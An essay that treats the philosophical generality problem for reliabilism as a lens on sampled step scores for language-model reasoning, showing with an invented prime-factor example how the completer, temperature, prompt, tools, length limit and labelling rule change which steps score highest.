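Feldman's two problems about human beliefs both have close counterparts in step scoring. The counterpart of the single-case problem is greedy decoding, in which the completer always writes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Apart from small numerical differences between runs, a greedy completer produces the same continuation every time it starts from a given prefix. That continuation has probability 1 in the formula for the step value, so the value is 1 if the continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. After the faulty subtraction in Maya's problem, a greedy completer would probably halve the 6 dollars and finish with 3, so the step would score 0 instead of 0.125.

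Goldman first observed that a type with one instance must be completely reliable or completely unreliable, assuming that reliability is only a matter of actual frequency. A coin tossed only once has a record of all heads or all tails, but its propensity to land heads may still be one half. Greedy decoding is a harder case, because switching from frequency to propensity doesn't help. Every run of the completer from the same prefix is identical, so its propensity to succeed is also either zero or one.

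Greedy scores can also jump when the completer's tendency hardly changes. Suppose the final answer depends on one token, and the completer gives the right token a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49. Sampling gives the prefix a value of 0.51, and greedy decoding gives it 1. If a slight rewording of the prefix reverses the two probabilities, the sampled value drops to 0.49 and the greedy value drops to 0.

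The extreme values come from using a single prefix as the class. A greedy completer that answers 700 of 1,000 problems correctly has a success rate of 70%, which may be a good measure of its reliability on problems of that kind. But this average doesn't grade any particular step, and using it to grade steps would give every step 0.7.

That would be an ordinary no-distinction problem. A more common one occurs when training rewards only the final answer. Every step of Maya's solution then receives the same 0, including the correct calculation that four pens cost 12 dollars. Researchers began scoring individual steps partly to avoid this problem.

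The completer can also keep step scores from distinguishing good steps from bad ones. If it succeeds from anywhere, perhaps because it ignores earlier mistakes and solves the problem again, every step gets a value near 1. If it always fails, every step gets 0, so on a hard problem an excellent first step scores the same as a serious mistake. In both cases V(x, h) is the same for every h, so it measures only how well the completer does on the problem.

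Feldman's problem comes from describing the process too broadly, and a narrower description can solve it. Here the description already specifies one completer and one prefix, and more detail would not separate the steps. Separating them requires a different completer whose success depends on what the earlier steps contain. Equal scores alone don't show that the completer needs changing, because a solution without mistakes could also score near 1 at every step. A researcher can check by inserting a known error and seeing whether the score falls.

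### What replaying a prefix changes

Smith cannot repeat her first look at the maple, because when she looks again she remembers what she concluded before, and the light has changed. To estimate how reliable she was, we have to group that first look with other episodes that resemble it. The generality problem is the question of which resemblances matter.

A researcher can run the same model from the same prefix many times with the same settings. The model retains nothing from earlier runs, so only the random choices differ. The type "this completer continuing from this prefix" is far narrower than "vision in good light", but it can have thousands of instances. If the completer samples, the type's success rate can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so even a very narrow type need not be perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

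This partly answers a doubt that Conee and Feldman raise in a note. They consider a version of reliabilism that avoids types by assessing the particular episode, but they find it hard to make sense of the claim that one sequence of events has a tendency towards true beliefs. For a completer at a given prefix, the claim is clear enough, because the sampling probabilities fix the completer's chance of success. Each run is a new episode, so the researcher is still measuring a type, but the type is narrow enough to do much of what a reliabilist might have wanted from assessing a single episode.

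Sampling also avoids one consequence of the rule that favoured Jones. Conee and Feldman point out that under that rule, each type can normally lead to only one belief. Any process that ends in a mathematical truth therefore counts as perfectly reliable, however foolish it is. A prefix can lead to different answers. Some continuations of Maya's second step end in 3 and others in 4, so the completer can be wrong even though the answer to the problem is a necessary truth. The difficulty returns only if the completer always gives the same answer, for example because it has memorised it.

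Computers usually make random choices with a generator that starts from a number called a seed. Repeating a run with the same seed and set-up gives the same continuation, so if the description is narrow enough to include the seed, the success rate is 0 or 1 again. Sampling avoids this single-case problem because researchers leave the seed out of the description. This is reasonable, since the seed has nothing to do with pens or prices. Yet it helped cause the text, so a rule that included every causal factor would include the seed. Leaving it out is an easy judgment about relevance, but reliabilism needs a rule for making such judgments.

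### The choice of completer

Replaying also leaves the harder choice of which completer to use. The faulty subtraction in Maya's solution has a value of 0.125 under the completer from the original example, but it might have a value of 0.875 under one that rechecks every subtraction, and 0 under a greedy one. All three values could be accurately measured, each over a type with as many instances as we want. The numbers would be much more precise than any we had for Smith's belief, but we would still have to decide which type is the relevant one.

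Existing methods use different completers. *Math-Shepherd* got its labels from a completer with 7 billion parameters, while *ProcessThinker* generates continuations with the model being trained. That model changes during training, so the same step after the same prefix can have different values at different times. Each choice may suit its purpose, but that doesn't show that either one measures the reliability of the process that produced the step.

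Goldman later argued that we can often judge reliability without naming a process type. In an example reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry watches Geraldine shoot baskets. She uses roughly the same technique each time and makes more than 80% of her shots. Henry can't describe her technique in detail, but he can reasonably conclude that she uses some fairly reliable process. In much the same way, a researcher who counts successful continuations can judge a completer's reliability without knowing how it works inside.

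This defends measuring a process from outside, but Henry's figure still applies only to a class of shots, those taken by one player with one technique. Shots from the far end of the court would give a different figure. These limits don't matter as long as Henry is asking about shots like the ones he watched. But someone scoring Maya's subtraction has several completers to choose from, and whether the step is rated as good can depend on which one they use.

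Other defenders of reliabilism reply that rival theories face the problem too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Juan Comesaña argues that any theory of justified belief must say what a belief is based on, and that this raises the generality problem or something very like it. *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem*, a 2016 doctoral dissertation, similarly argues that if reliabilists must supply an account of relevant types, so must supporters of almost every competing theory. If so, the problem is no reason to prefer evidentialism, but it remains a problem for anyone who has three different success rates for the same step.

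Olsson remarks in a note that, although philosophers usually look for a unique type, it would be enough to find a class of types that are all reliable or all unreliable. For rollouts, this means that the choice of completer doesn't matter when every reasonable candidate leads to the same verdict. If a wide range of completers usually succeed when they start before a step and usually fail when they start after it, we can call the step harmful without deciding which success rate is the right one. Maya's subtraction is harder to judge, because a completer that checks its work will often recover from the mistake and one that doesn't will usually repeat it. Even naming the model wouldn't settle the success rate after her mistake, since the same model can recover more or less often under different sampling settings.

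## Which choices fix the class of continuations

A full description of a class of continuations must state the completer's weights (the numbers set in training), temperature, prompt, tools and length limit; the number of continuations drawn; the rule that turns successes into a label; the range of problems; and the test for whether an answer is right. Changing any of these can change the same step's score. Some changes also reverse which of two steps scores higher, which matters more to anyone using the scores to choose between steps.

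One competition problem can illustrate all of them. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, use it to show how much attempts at a single question vary. The task is to find the smallest odd prime that divides 2019^8 + 1, and the answer is 97. Suppose that three solutions open with these steps:

- Step a, the shortcut: "Any odd prime factor of this number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16." This is true, and it leaves only 17 and 97 to test below 100.
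- Step b, the casework: "Try the odd primes in order. Dividing by 3 leaves remainder 1, so 3 is not a factor." This is also true, but 97 is the 24th odd prime, so 23 more divisions follow.
- Step c, the false claim: "17 is a factor of this number." The remainder is actually 2, as anyone who does the division will find.

### The completer's weights

The table below gives invented step values for a weak completer and a strong one. The last two columns give the values when a researcher picks one of the two at random for each continuation.

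| Step | Weak | Strong | 50% strong | 70% strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, shortcut | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.695 |
| b, casework | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| c, false claim | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.645 |

The weak completer can do repeated division, but it can seldom use the fact about 16, and it usually accepts the claim about 17. Its order is b, a, c. The strong completer uses the fact about 16 well as a shortcut. It also checks the claim about 17, finds the remainder of 2 and starts again with its own method. It does worst from the casework, which commits it to 23 divisions, any of which it could get wrong, so its order is a, c, b.

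If a step needs a value of at least 0.5 to pass, no step passes with the weak completer and all three pass with the strong one, so neither result separates the true steps from the false one. *SCAN* (2025), a study of noise in sampled labels, attributes wrong labels mainly to the limits of the completer. The weak completer's rejections of the two true steps are errors of this kind, but the strong completer's approval of the false step results from its skill.

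Averaging over completers still requires a choice of weights. If w is the share of continuations from the strong completer, the average success rates are 0.10 + 0.85w for the shortcut, 0.40 + 0.30w for the casework and 0.05 + 0.85w for the false claim. The shortcut scores higher than the casework when w is above about 0.55, and the false claim does when w is above about 0.64. A threshold of 0.5 passes both true steps and rejects the false one only if w is between 0.47 and 0.53, and a researcher could aim for that range only by already knowing which steps were true.

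### Temperature and prompt

Temperature controls how often the completer picks a token other than the most probable one. At 0 it never does (greedy decoding), and higher settings make unlikely tokens more probable. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on each question separately. They ran four models on programming, mathematics and social-reasoning questions, and typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

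For nearly every question, the success rate either starts at 1 at temperature 0 and falls as the temperature rises, or starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Some questions of the second kind peak at a temperature just above 0, because a little randomness is enough to move the model off a wrong first choice. Orly and colleagues also found that the number of questions that share a good temperature falls slowly as the questions get harder.

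They measured whole questions. But a completer treats a question plus a written step as another text to continue, so each prefix presumably has its own curve of success rate against temperature. If two of these curves cross, moving the temperature past the crossing reverses the order of the steps. At temperature 0, the weak completer might always succeed from the shortcut and never from the casework, even though its success rates at the temperature used for the table are 0.40 from the casework and 0.10 from the shortcut.

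An average over many questions can hide such changes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four models on 1,094 factual questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and the models' ranking stayed the same. This is reassuring for comparing models but less so for scoring steps, because a single question's rate can jump between 0.5 and 0 or 1 while opposite jumps on other questions cancel it out in the average.

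The prompt can matter as much, especially for the false claim. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open-source models the same error in two places. In one condition the error stood in the user's message, and in the other it stood in the model's own unfinished reply. The models often corrected the user's error and then let the identical error stand when it appeared to be their own. Tsui defines the blind spot as

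blind spot = 1 − (success rate after own error) / (success rate after user's error)

and reports an average of 64.5%. These were models without special training in long reasoning, and two commercial models of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

Suppose the strong completer's 0.90 after the false claim is its rate when the claim comes from a user. If the claim appeared in the completer's own reply instead, the average blind spot would lower the rate to 0.90 × 0.355, or about 0.32, and the false claim would fall from second place to last. The step has the same words in both cases, so a researcher who reports only the model and the step leaves out whose turn the step appears in, which changes the order.

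A single extra word can also change the result. When Tsui added "Wait" after the models' errors, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested whether "Wait" also makes models revise correct steps, by inserting either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after them. One base model then changed a value in 3.8% of cases with either word. Model judges reported more revising after "Wait,", but they agreed poorly with human experts. If both results hold for the same completer, adding "Wait" would raise the score of the false claim and leave the scores of the true steps about the same.

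### Tools and the length limit

A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, should help the casework most, because a short loop can replace the 23 remaining divisions. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) argues that working through a long repeated computation in words wastes space and invites mistakes, particularly in large searches and problems with many cases. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models with code were more likely than models with text alone to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, on all four mathematics benchmarks it used. Performance dropped sharply when the experimenters switched off code execution for a model trained with it.

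But the interpreter may help so much that the scores no longer separate the steps. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes models that turn a problem into one that a program can solve by search or enumeration, and the prime-factor problem is already in that form. After any of the three steps, a completer with an interpreter can write a few lines of code that try every odd number in turn and print 97, so all three values approach 1.

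The length limit works differently, since it can lower a score without any mistake in the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues treat every attempt as having three possible outcomes by a given limit: a right answer, a wrong answer, or no answer yet. The step value is then a product:

value = (chance of finishing within the limit) × (chance of being right, given that it finished)

The three recorded attempts at the prime-factor problem, all by one model with 8 billion parameters, show both influences. One attempt used the shortcut and reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another began with the same shortcut but got a remainder wrong, rejected 97, and ended with 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third tested small primes one at a time and had reached 43 when it hit the 4,096-token limit.

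The strong completer's 0.70 after the casework might arise in the same way. Suppose that it finishes 75% of its attempts and gets 14 out of 15 of those right, and that the unfinished quarter count as failures. If the researcher lifts the limit and the newly finished attempts are right as often as the others, the success rate after the casework rises to 0.93. This is above the 0.90 after the false claim, provided that the attempts from the false claim were already finishing. A tighter limit that lets only 40% finish would lower the rate after the casework to 0.37, even though the casework is equally sound in all three cases.

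Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2018), in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, which first appeared in 2008, label their estimate with the policy π, the number of steps T after which they cut off a rollout, and the number of rollouts K. They show that when one action is truly better than another, a long enough T will rank them correctly, but the required length grows without bound as the two actions get closer in value.

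The token limit a language model needs depends on the model and the problem. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning, a model trained to write long solutions, from 72.23% to 53.48%, while models that answer briefly lost little. Beyond some point, raising the limit hardly changes the results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens turned 197 of 512 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, but in a separate test, limits of 1,024 and 4,096 gave the same result on 99.47% of 1,319 answers. Even 32,768 tokens can be too few for some problems. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), that limit cut off under 1% of answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but up to 11% on the harder AIME contest.

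These settings also affect one another. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model with weights compressed to two bits each. At temperature 0, the model often got stuck repeating itself, and 26.2% of its attempts reached the length limit. At temperature 0.6, that share fell to 13.2%, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. The effect of temperature measured under one length limit therefore partly reflects that limit.

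### The number of continuations and the labelling rule

Write q for a step's value under the chosen completer, and K for the number of continuations drawn (earlier, K stood for the number that succeeded). If the continuations are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − q)^K, so the earlier formula for the hard label becomes

chance of a positive hard label = 1 − (1 − q)^K

With the weak completer, this gives:

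| Step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, shortcut | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | >0.99 |
| b, casework | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.98 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| c, false claim | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

The casework is more likely than not to get a positive label once K reaches 2, the shortcut once K reaches 7, and the false claim once K reaches 14. Raising K therefore lets more steps pass, but it doesn't change their expected order, because a step with a larger q is less likely to fail on each rollout and so less likely to fail on all K. The order also stays the same under any rule that requires a fixed minimum number of successes out of K. But changing the completer changes the values of q and can put them in a different order.

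The order holds only for the expected labels. With eight continuations from the weak completer, the chance that the false claim gets a 1 and the shortcut gets a 0 is about one in seven.

The formula also requires every continuation to have the same q. Suppose a researcher picks one completer at random for each step, the strong one with probability 0.7, and draws all of that step's continuations from it. With one continuation per step, the chances are the same as in the earlier table: 0.695 for the shortcut (a), 0.61 for the casework (b) and 0.645 for the false claim (c), so the order is a, c, b. With eight, they rise to 0.87, 0.99 and 0.80, and the order becomes b, a, c. The extra continuations change the order because the formula applies to each completer separately, before the averaging. A researcher who mixes completers therefore has to say whether the completer is chosen once per continuation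 or once per step.

Researchers disagree about the labelling rule. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends that those who must rely on sampled labels count a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. One reason is that many completely correct steps have soft labels below 1, such as the weak completer's 0.10 after the shortcut, and training on these labels blurs the difference between good steps and bad ones. Yet *GenPRM* (2025) notes that many steps with scores above 0 are wrong, as the false claim is here. *MM-PRM* (2025) keeps the soft label, arguing that the score reflects the difficulty of the problem as well as the correctness of the step. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) offers some support for keeping the count. In its statistical model, a positive label is less likely to be mistaken when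 more of the continuations succeeded, and the hard label does not record how many did.

*GenPRM* divides a step's score by the score of the prefix before it and compares the ratio with a threshold. This allows for difficulty, since a step that raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20 passes easily. But the result still depends on the completer. Suppose the weak completer solves the prime-factor problem from the bare question 20% of the time and the strong one 92% of the time. The ratios for a, b and c are then 0.5, 2 and 0.25 for the weak completer, and 1.03, 0.76 and 0.98 for the strong one. At a threshold of 0.8, the weak completer passes only b, the casework, while the strong one passes a and c, the shortcut and the false claim. All three steps start from the same question, so dividing by its score can change which steps pass but not how each completer ranks them.

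### Sampling error and the choice of class

Two researchers who report different scores for the same step may have drawn different samples from one class of continuations, or they may have used different classes. Drawing more continuations reduces the first kind of difference. For q = 0.5, the soft label's standard error falls from about 0.18 with eight continuations to about 0.018 with 800. The second kind remains and becomes clearer, because as K grows, the weak completer's score for the shortcut approaches 0.10 and the strong completer's approaches 0.95.

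*Advantage-Guided Gate* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on sampling error. With probability at least 1 − η, the average over m continuations from a policy π₀ differs from the true value under π₀ by at most √(log(2/η)/(2m)). At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.48 for eight continuations, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 738. However many continuations are sampled, their average still estimates the value under π₀, the policy that generated them.

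Even within one class, establishing a small difference takes many continuations. In the equal mixture, the casework has a success rate of 0.55 and the shortcut 0.525. For that gap to be twice its standard error, each step needs about 3,200 continuations. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis noticed in their early experiments that most of the effort went into comparing actions that were equal or nearly so. They proposed to stop sampling wherever one action was already clearly ahead and to use the remaining rollouts on the unclear cases. That is a good way to save work, but with these two steps it would use thousands of continuations to establish a lead that vanishes when the strong completer's share goes from 50% to 55%.

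The same distinction applies to the "learned reliability" of Li and colleagues. Their model outputs a predicted success rate and a concentration, which is high when the model's distribution over the rate is narrow. The concentration measures confidence in the estimated success rate of the completer that produced the training labels. A model trained on the weak completer's counts could justifiably output 0.10 with high concentration, as could a model trained on the strong completer's counts for 0.95. Statisticians would call both estimates reliable, in a different sense from Goldman's.

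### The range of problems

So far all the continuations have answered one question. If a researcher averages over versions with other numbers in place of 2019 and 8, the choice of numbers affects the score. The smallest odd prime factor of 2018^2 + 1 is 5, so the casework takes only two divisions, and even the weak completer should nearly always succeed. If the smallest odd prime factor has six digits, casework by hand is hopeless. The weak completer's average can therefore be almost anything, depending on how many problems of each sort the range includes.

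The claim that 17 is a factor raises a further difficulty because it is true in some versions of the problem. For example, 17 divides 2026^8 + 1, and it divides n^8 + 1 for eight of the seventeen possible remainders of n divided by 17. If the corresponding step is always "17 is a factor of this number", it is true in nearly half of the problems, and its average mixes the rewards after a true statement with the rate of recovery from a false one. If the corresponding step is "a false claim that some prime is a factor", it is always false, but someone has to check each version before including it.

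A wide range also makes it harder to use one threshold. *MM-PRM* points out that a sound step in a very hard problem can have a low score. With a threshold of 0.5, an excellent start on an AIME problem may fail while a careless start on a school exercise passes. A reward model trained on these labels may partly learn to tell hard problems from easy ones.

### What counts as success

For the prime-factor problem, a program can compare each final answer with 97. This is a good test partly because a completer is unlikely to hit on 97 by chance. Suppose instead that the question offers two options, 97 and 353. If a completer reasons its way to the right option with probability s, and otherwise picks one of n options at random, then

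value = s + (1 − s)/n

If s takes the weak completer's original values, the success rates with two options become 0.55 for the shortcut, 0.70 for the casework and 0.525 for the false claim. All three now pass the threshold of 0.5, the gaps between them have halved, and more than four-fifths of the right answers that follow the shortcut are guesses. The hard label does even worse, because with eight continuations a step from which the completer can only guess gets a positive label 99.6% of the time.

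Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the two situations with real models. On MATH-500, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check solutions against reference solutions and found that right answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare. They then looked at models' judgments of which of two responses to a user was better, and counted the reasoning as flawed if it overlapped too little with the reasons people had given for the same judgment. The reasoning was flawed in 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those made by a model with 7 billion parameters.

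Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the size of the answer space. Mathematical problems usually have many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one, whereas a model choosing between two options can be right by luck. They add that people who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. The explanation is convincing but may be incomplete, because the two tasks differ in other ways, and a model may have a good reason that no human reviewer mentioned.

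The low rate of lucky answers on MATH-500 also comes from solutions that models wrote from the start. When a researcher makes a completer continue from the false claim about 17, every successful continuation contains a false statement, however well the completer reasons afterwards. So the low rate doesn't show that success is good evidence that the steps in a given prefix are correct.

Even when the answer space is large, a completer can guess the right answer if it makes many attempts. If each continuation has a 1% chance of a lucky right answer, 64 continuations have a nearly even chance of producing a positive hard label. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which drew 1,024 attempts per question, guarded against lucky guesses on AIME problems that a model solved in under 3% of attempts by having GPT-5 review the written reasoning alongside solutions by people.

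Many questions have no answer key. One substitute is a vote, in which the most common answer among the continuations counts as right. A vote measures agreement, which tracks truth when the completer is usually right. With the strong completer, 97 wins easily and every step keeps its score. With the weak completer, a vote can reverse the scores. If we pool equal numbers of its continuations from the three steps, 97 gets about 18% of the votes. If 85% of the continuations from the false claim end with 17, then 17 gets at least 28% of the votes and will probably win. If it does, the false claim scores at least 0.85 because it led the completer to repeat it, and the true steps score well only to the extent that their continuations also end with 17.

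Another substitute is a model that judges the answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A step of value q then scores 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), so with the weak completer, a, b and c score 0.36, 0.54 and 0.33. These scores are closer together than the true values, but their order is the same as long as the judge's acceptance rates are the same for every step. The rates may differ, however. If the false claim leads to confident, tidy solutions and the judge accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the claim's score rises to 0.615, the highest of the three. Drawing more continuations would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of the score more precise.

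Judges vary widely in accuracy. Wang and colleagues had three models decide whether the reasons given for a choice were sound, and checked the verdicts on a small sample of 49 examples that the researchers had labelled themselves. The most accurate model was right 73% of the time, another 49% and the cheapest 27%. Accuracy improved greatly when the models could compare the reasons with ones that people had written, which gave them something close to an answer key. The best model reached 92% when the comparison was restricted to the main arguments.

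Programming lies somewhere in between, because tests can check a program without a reference answer. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, cite evidence that such tests sometimes pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. Completing an attempt at a long programming task is also expensive, so they had a model score unfinished attempts against a list of criteria for the task. Across 21,938 pairs of attempts, the scores matched the test results on which attempt was better 60.9% of the time. The mismatches could come from scoring mistakes, from good work that the tests don't reward, or from what happened later in the attempt. A model trained on these scores solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, slightly more than the 49.7% for one trained on the test results. The scores can therefore be useful for training even though they often disagree with the tests.

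## Statistical rules for choosing the class

The generality problem is closely related to what statisticians call the reference class problem, which arises when they want the probability of a single event but have only rates for groups of events. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, borrow an example from Bolinger. At a rodeo, 99% of the crowd did not pay for admission, compared with a third of the Canadians and 10% of the former Boy Scouts. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99, 0.33 or 0.10, depending on which group one uses.

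Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. This rules out the whole crowd, but it doesn't decide between the Scouts and the Canadians, because neither group contains the other and nobody has figures for people who belong to both. In such cases Reichenbach would draw no conclusion until he knew more about the overlap.

Researchers can sample as many rollouts as they need for any class defined by a prefix. For example, the weak completer solves the prime-factor problem from the shortcut one time in ten. To find its success rate when the next word is "Testing", a researcher can add that word to the prefix and sample a thousand continuations. The same method works for the next ten words or the next ten lines. An insurer has to stop narrowing the class when the data run out, but a researcher can continue until the prefix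 includes the final answer, at which point the success rate is 0 or 1. Reichenbach's advice therefore gives no reason to stop at the class with a success rate of 0.10.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide reasoning and decisions, although philosophers often treat it as a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. He divides it into a metaphysical question, what the probability of an event is, and an epistemological one, which probability someone should rely on. He thinks the metaphysical question goes away once we accept that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Alfred, for example, then has no single probability of having failed to pay, only one given that he is a Scout, another given that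 he is Canadian, and so on. Hájek concedes that the epistemological question remains.

Step values are already conditional probabilities. After the shortcut, the probability of success is 0.10 given the weak completer and 0.95 given the strong one, and the two figures don't conflict. On Hájek's view, "the value of this step" is incomplete without a completer, just as "the distance to Paris" is incomplete without a starting point. But reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on one of these conditional rates, so they have to say which one.

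### Beebe's two stages

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, proposed a different rule for when to stop narrowing the class. He calls a class homogeneous if no further factor divides it into parts with different rates of the outcome. To find the probability that an event has that outcome, he uses the broadest homogeneous class containing the event. In 2004 James Beebe turned this idea into a rule for choosing process types, and Goldman later listed Beebe's rule among four solutions that deserved special attention.

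Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, explain that the rule has two stages. The first draws on David Marr's work on vision, which analyses a system by the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. Beebe accepts a type only if all its members

- solve the same information-processing problem,
- use the same procedure to solve it, and
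- share a cognitive architecture, meaning a complete set of basic cognitive capacities.

Processes of the same type may differ in their physical parts, but they must use the same procedure. "Vision" fails this test because people use many procedures to see. However, adding an irrelevant detail to a type that passes never makes it fail. If a specific way of recognising trees passes, so does the same way of recognising trees on a Wednesday.

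The second stage removes such details. Beebe counts a factor F as relevant to a type T if

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T)

One starts with the broadest type that passes the first stage and divides it by one relevant factor after another until none remain. For example, Smith sees a nearby maple from her window in good light. The short distance and good light both raise the success rate of her way of recognising trees, so they belong in the type. The day of the week is left out because it doesn't affect that rate.

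Beebe was writing about human beliefs, but his rule can be applied to continuations. The architecture condition fixes the completer. The weak and strong completers seem to differ in their basic capacities, so the rule excludes the equal mixture of the two and its success rate of 0.525. The second stage adds the temperature, prompt, tools and length limit wherever they change the success rate. So far, following the rule means using one completer with stated settings, which a careful researcher would probably do anyway.

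The procedure condition changes more. The strong completer succeeds 90% of the time after the false claim that 17 is a factor. Suppose that 95 of 100 continuations check the claim, reject it and start again, and that 90 of these reach 97. The other five build on the claim and answer 17. Rejecting a step and building on it are different procedures, so they belong to different types, with success rates of about 0.95 and 0. Neither rate matches the step value of 0.90. A researcher could discard the continuations that reject the step, but Beebe's rule does not call for that. The rule assigns each continuation to a type by what it did, so one step has two success rates.

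Requiring a single problem also means choosing how to describe it. Dutant and Olsson point out that Smith could be identifying the species of a tree, identifying the species of that particular tree, or finding out whether there are maples nearby. Likewise, a completer could be looking for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1, looking for the smallest such factor of any number of the form n^8 + 1, or finishing a solution that another model began. Beebe assumes that one description is correct for each episode, but Dutant and Olsson reply that this assumes part of the solution. If Beebe instead allowed either/or descriptions, a single broad type would cover all the problems. Then "vision" would pass the first stage, and so would "the weak completer or the strong one", which would bring back the mixture.

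### The collapse into truth

Goldman worried that the second stage might sometimes fail to produce a suitable class. Dutant and Olsson show that when it does produce one, the result is useless. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that the rule selects type T for an episode that produced a true belief.
2. Let T+ be the class of all episodes of T that produced true beliefs. T+ passes the first stage, because all its members belong to T, and its success rate is 1.
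3. If T's own success rate were below 1, it would differ from that of T+. Membership of T+ would then be a relevant factor, and T would need further division.
4. The rule selects only types that need no further division, so T's success rate is 1.

By the same argument, applied to the class T− of episodes that produced false beliefs, any type selected for a false belief has a success rate of 0. So either the rule selects no type, or it makes every true belief perfectly reliable and every false belief perfectly unreliable. In the second case, someone who believes out of wishful thinking that she will win a race, and then wins, would have a perfectly justified belief.

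One possible repair is to count a factor only if it moves the success rate across the threshold for reliability. With a threshold of 0.5, the weak completer's continuations from the shortcut, which succeed 10% of the time, would still be divided, because the successful ones form a separate class with a rate of 1. Every success again comes from a reliable type and every failure from an unreliable one.

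Ignoring small differences doesn't help either. Suppose that a factor must change the rate by more than 0.2. T+ then doesn't rule out a class with a rate of 0.8, because its rate differs by only 0.2, but T− does, because its rate differs by 0.8. Dutant and Olsson point out that any class containing both successes and failures has a rate at least 0.5 away from 0 or from 1. Preventing the collapse would therefore require ignoring changes as large as 0.5.

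Salmon had already guarded against this with a condition that Beebe left out. He allows only divisions that one can make without reference to the outcome in question. For draws from an urn of coloured balls, "every third draw" and "every draw after a red ball" are allowed, but "every draw of a red ball" is not. T+ is the class of successes, so Salmon's condition excludes it.

### Next tokens and seeds

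Language models don't need T+ for the same collapse to occur. Dutant and Olsson don't discuss them, but the argument carries over easily. Write a for a possible next token and h + a for the prefix with that token added. Then

V(x, h) = Σ π(a | x, h) · V(x, h + a)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The step value is the average of the values one token later. Unless these are all equal, the next token is a relevant factor, and the rule divides the continuations by it. Repeating this to the end of each continuation leaves classes with a success rate of 1 or 0.

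If a prefix's value V is strictly between 0 and 1, its continuations are never homogeneous, because each one ends in success or failure, so some token along the way must change the value. If we square each change in value from one token to the next and add up the squares along a continuation, the average total over continuations is V(1 − V). For the weak completer after the shortcut, that is 0.09.

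Salmon's condition allows most of these divisions. Anyone can check whether a continuation begins with "Testing" before it reaches an answer, and the description doesn't mention success. He might well exclude the last division, between continuations that end in 97 and those that don't. In the urn example, he also bans picking out the red balls as those whose colour is farthest from violet in the spectrum, because that is only another way of saying "red". But a continuation that tests 17 first and one that goes straight to 97 differ in their chances long before either states an answer.

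A stricter ban would allow only factors that are in place when the continuation starts, because the score is meant to describe the completer's position at the end of the step, and what it writes later is not part of that position. This ban excludes the next tokens but not the seed, which a program can set before sampling begins and which determines whether the continuation succeeds. People may not know in advance which seeds succeed, but Beebe requires objective homogeneity, so a relevant division counts against a class even if it is unknown.

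One could leave out the seed because data and computation are limited. Roth and Tolbert observe that nobody can find or even verify an objectively homogeneous class with finite data and computation, because the class must be homogeneous under every possible division. They favour multicalibration, a method from computer science that considers only classes large enough to measure and simple enough to identify with limited computing. A single seed is too rare to form such a class. The successful seeds taken together may be common enough, but there is presumably no way to identify them with much less computation than running them all. This is a principled reason to ignore seeds, though it makes the value of a step depend on how much data and computation someone has. If a researcher found a quick way to predict the completer's answer from the seed, the relevant class would change, even though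 the step and the completer stayed the same.

Dutant and Olsson also consider banning everything except natural kinds, the kinds that appear in scientific laws. "Successful episodes of T" is probably not a natural kind. They find this promising, but a psychologist, a neurologist and a chemist could each classify the same belief-forming process differently, and combining their classifications might produce categories that appear in no law. With a language model, the restriction could even restore the collapse, because programmers describe sampling in terms of tokens and seeds. A mathematician would instead sort the continuations by method of proof, and one would need a reason to prefer that classification.

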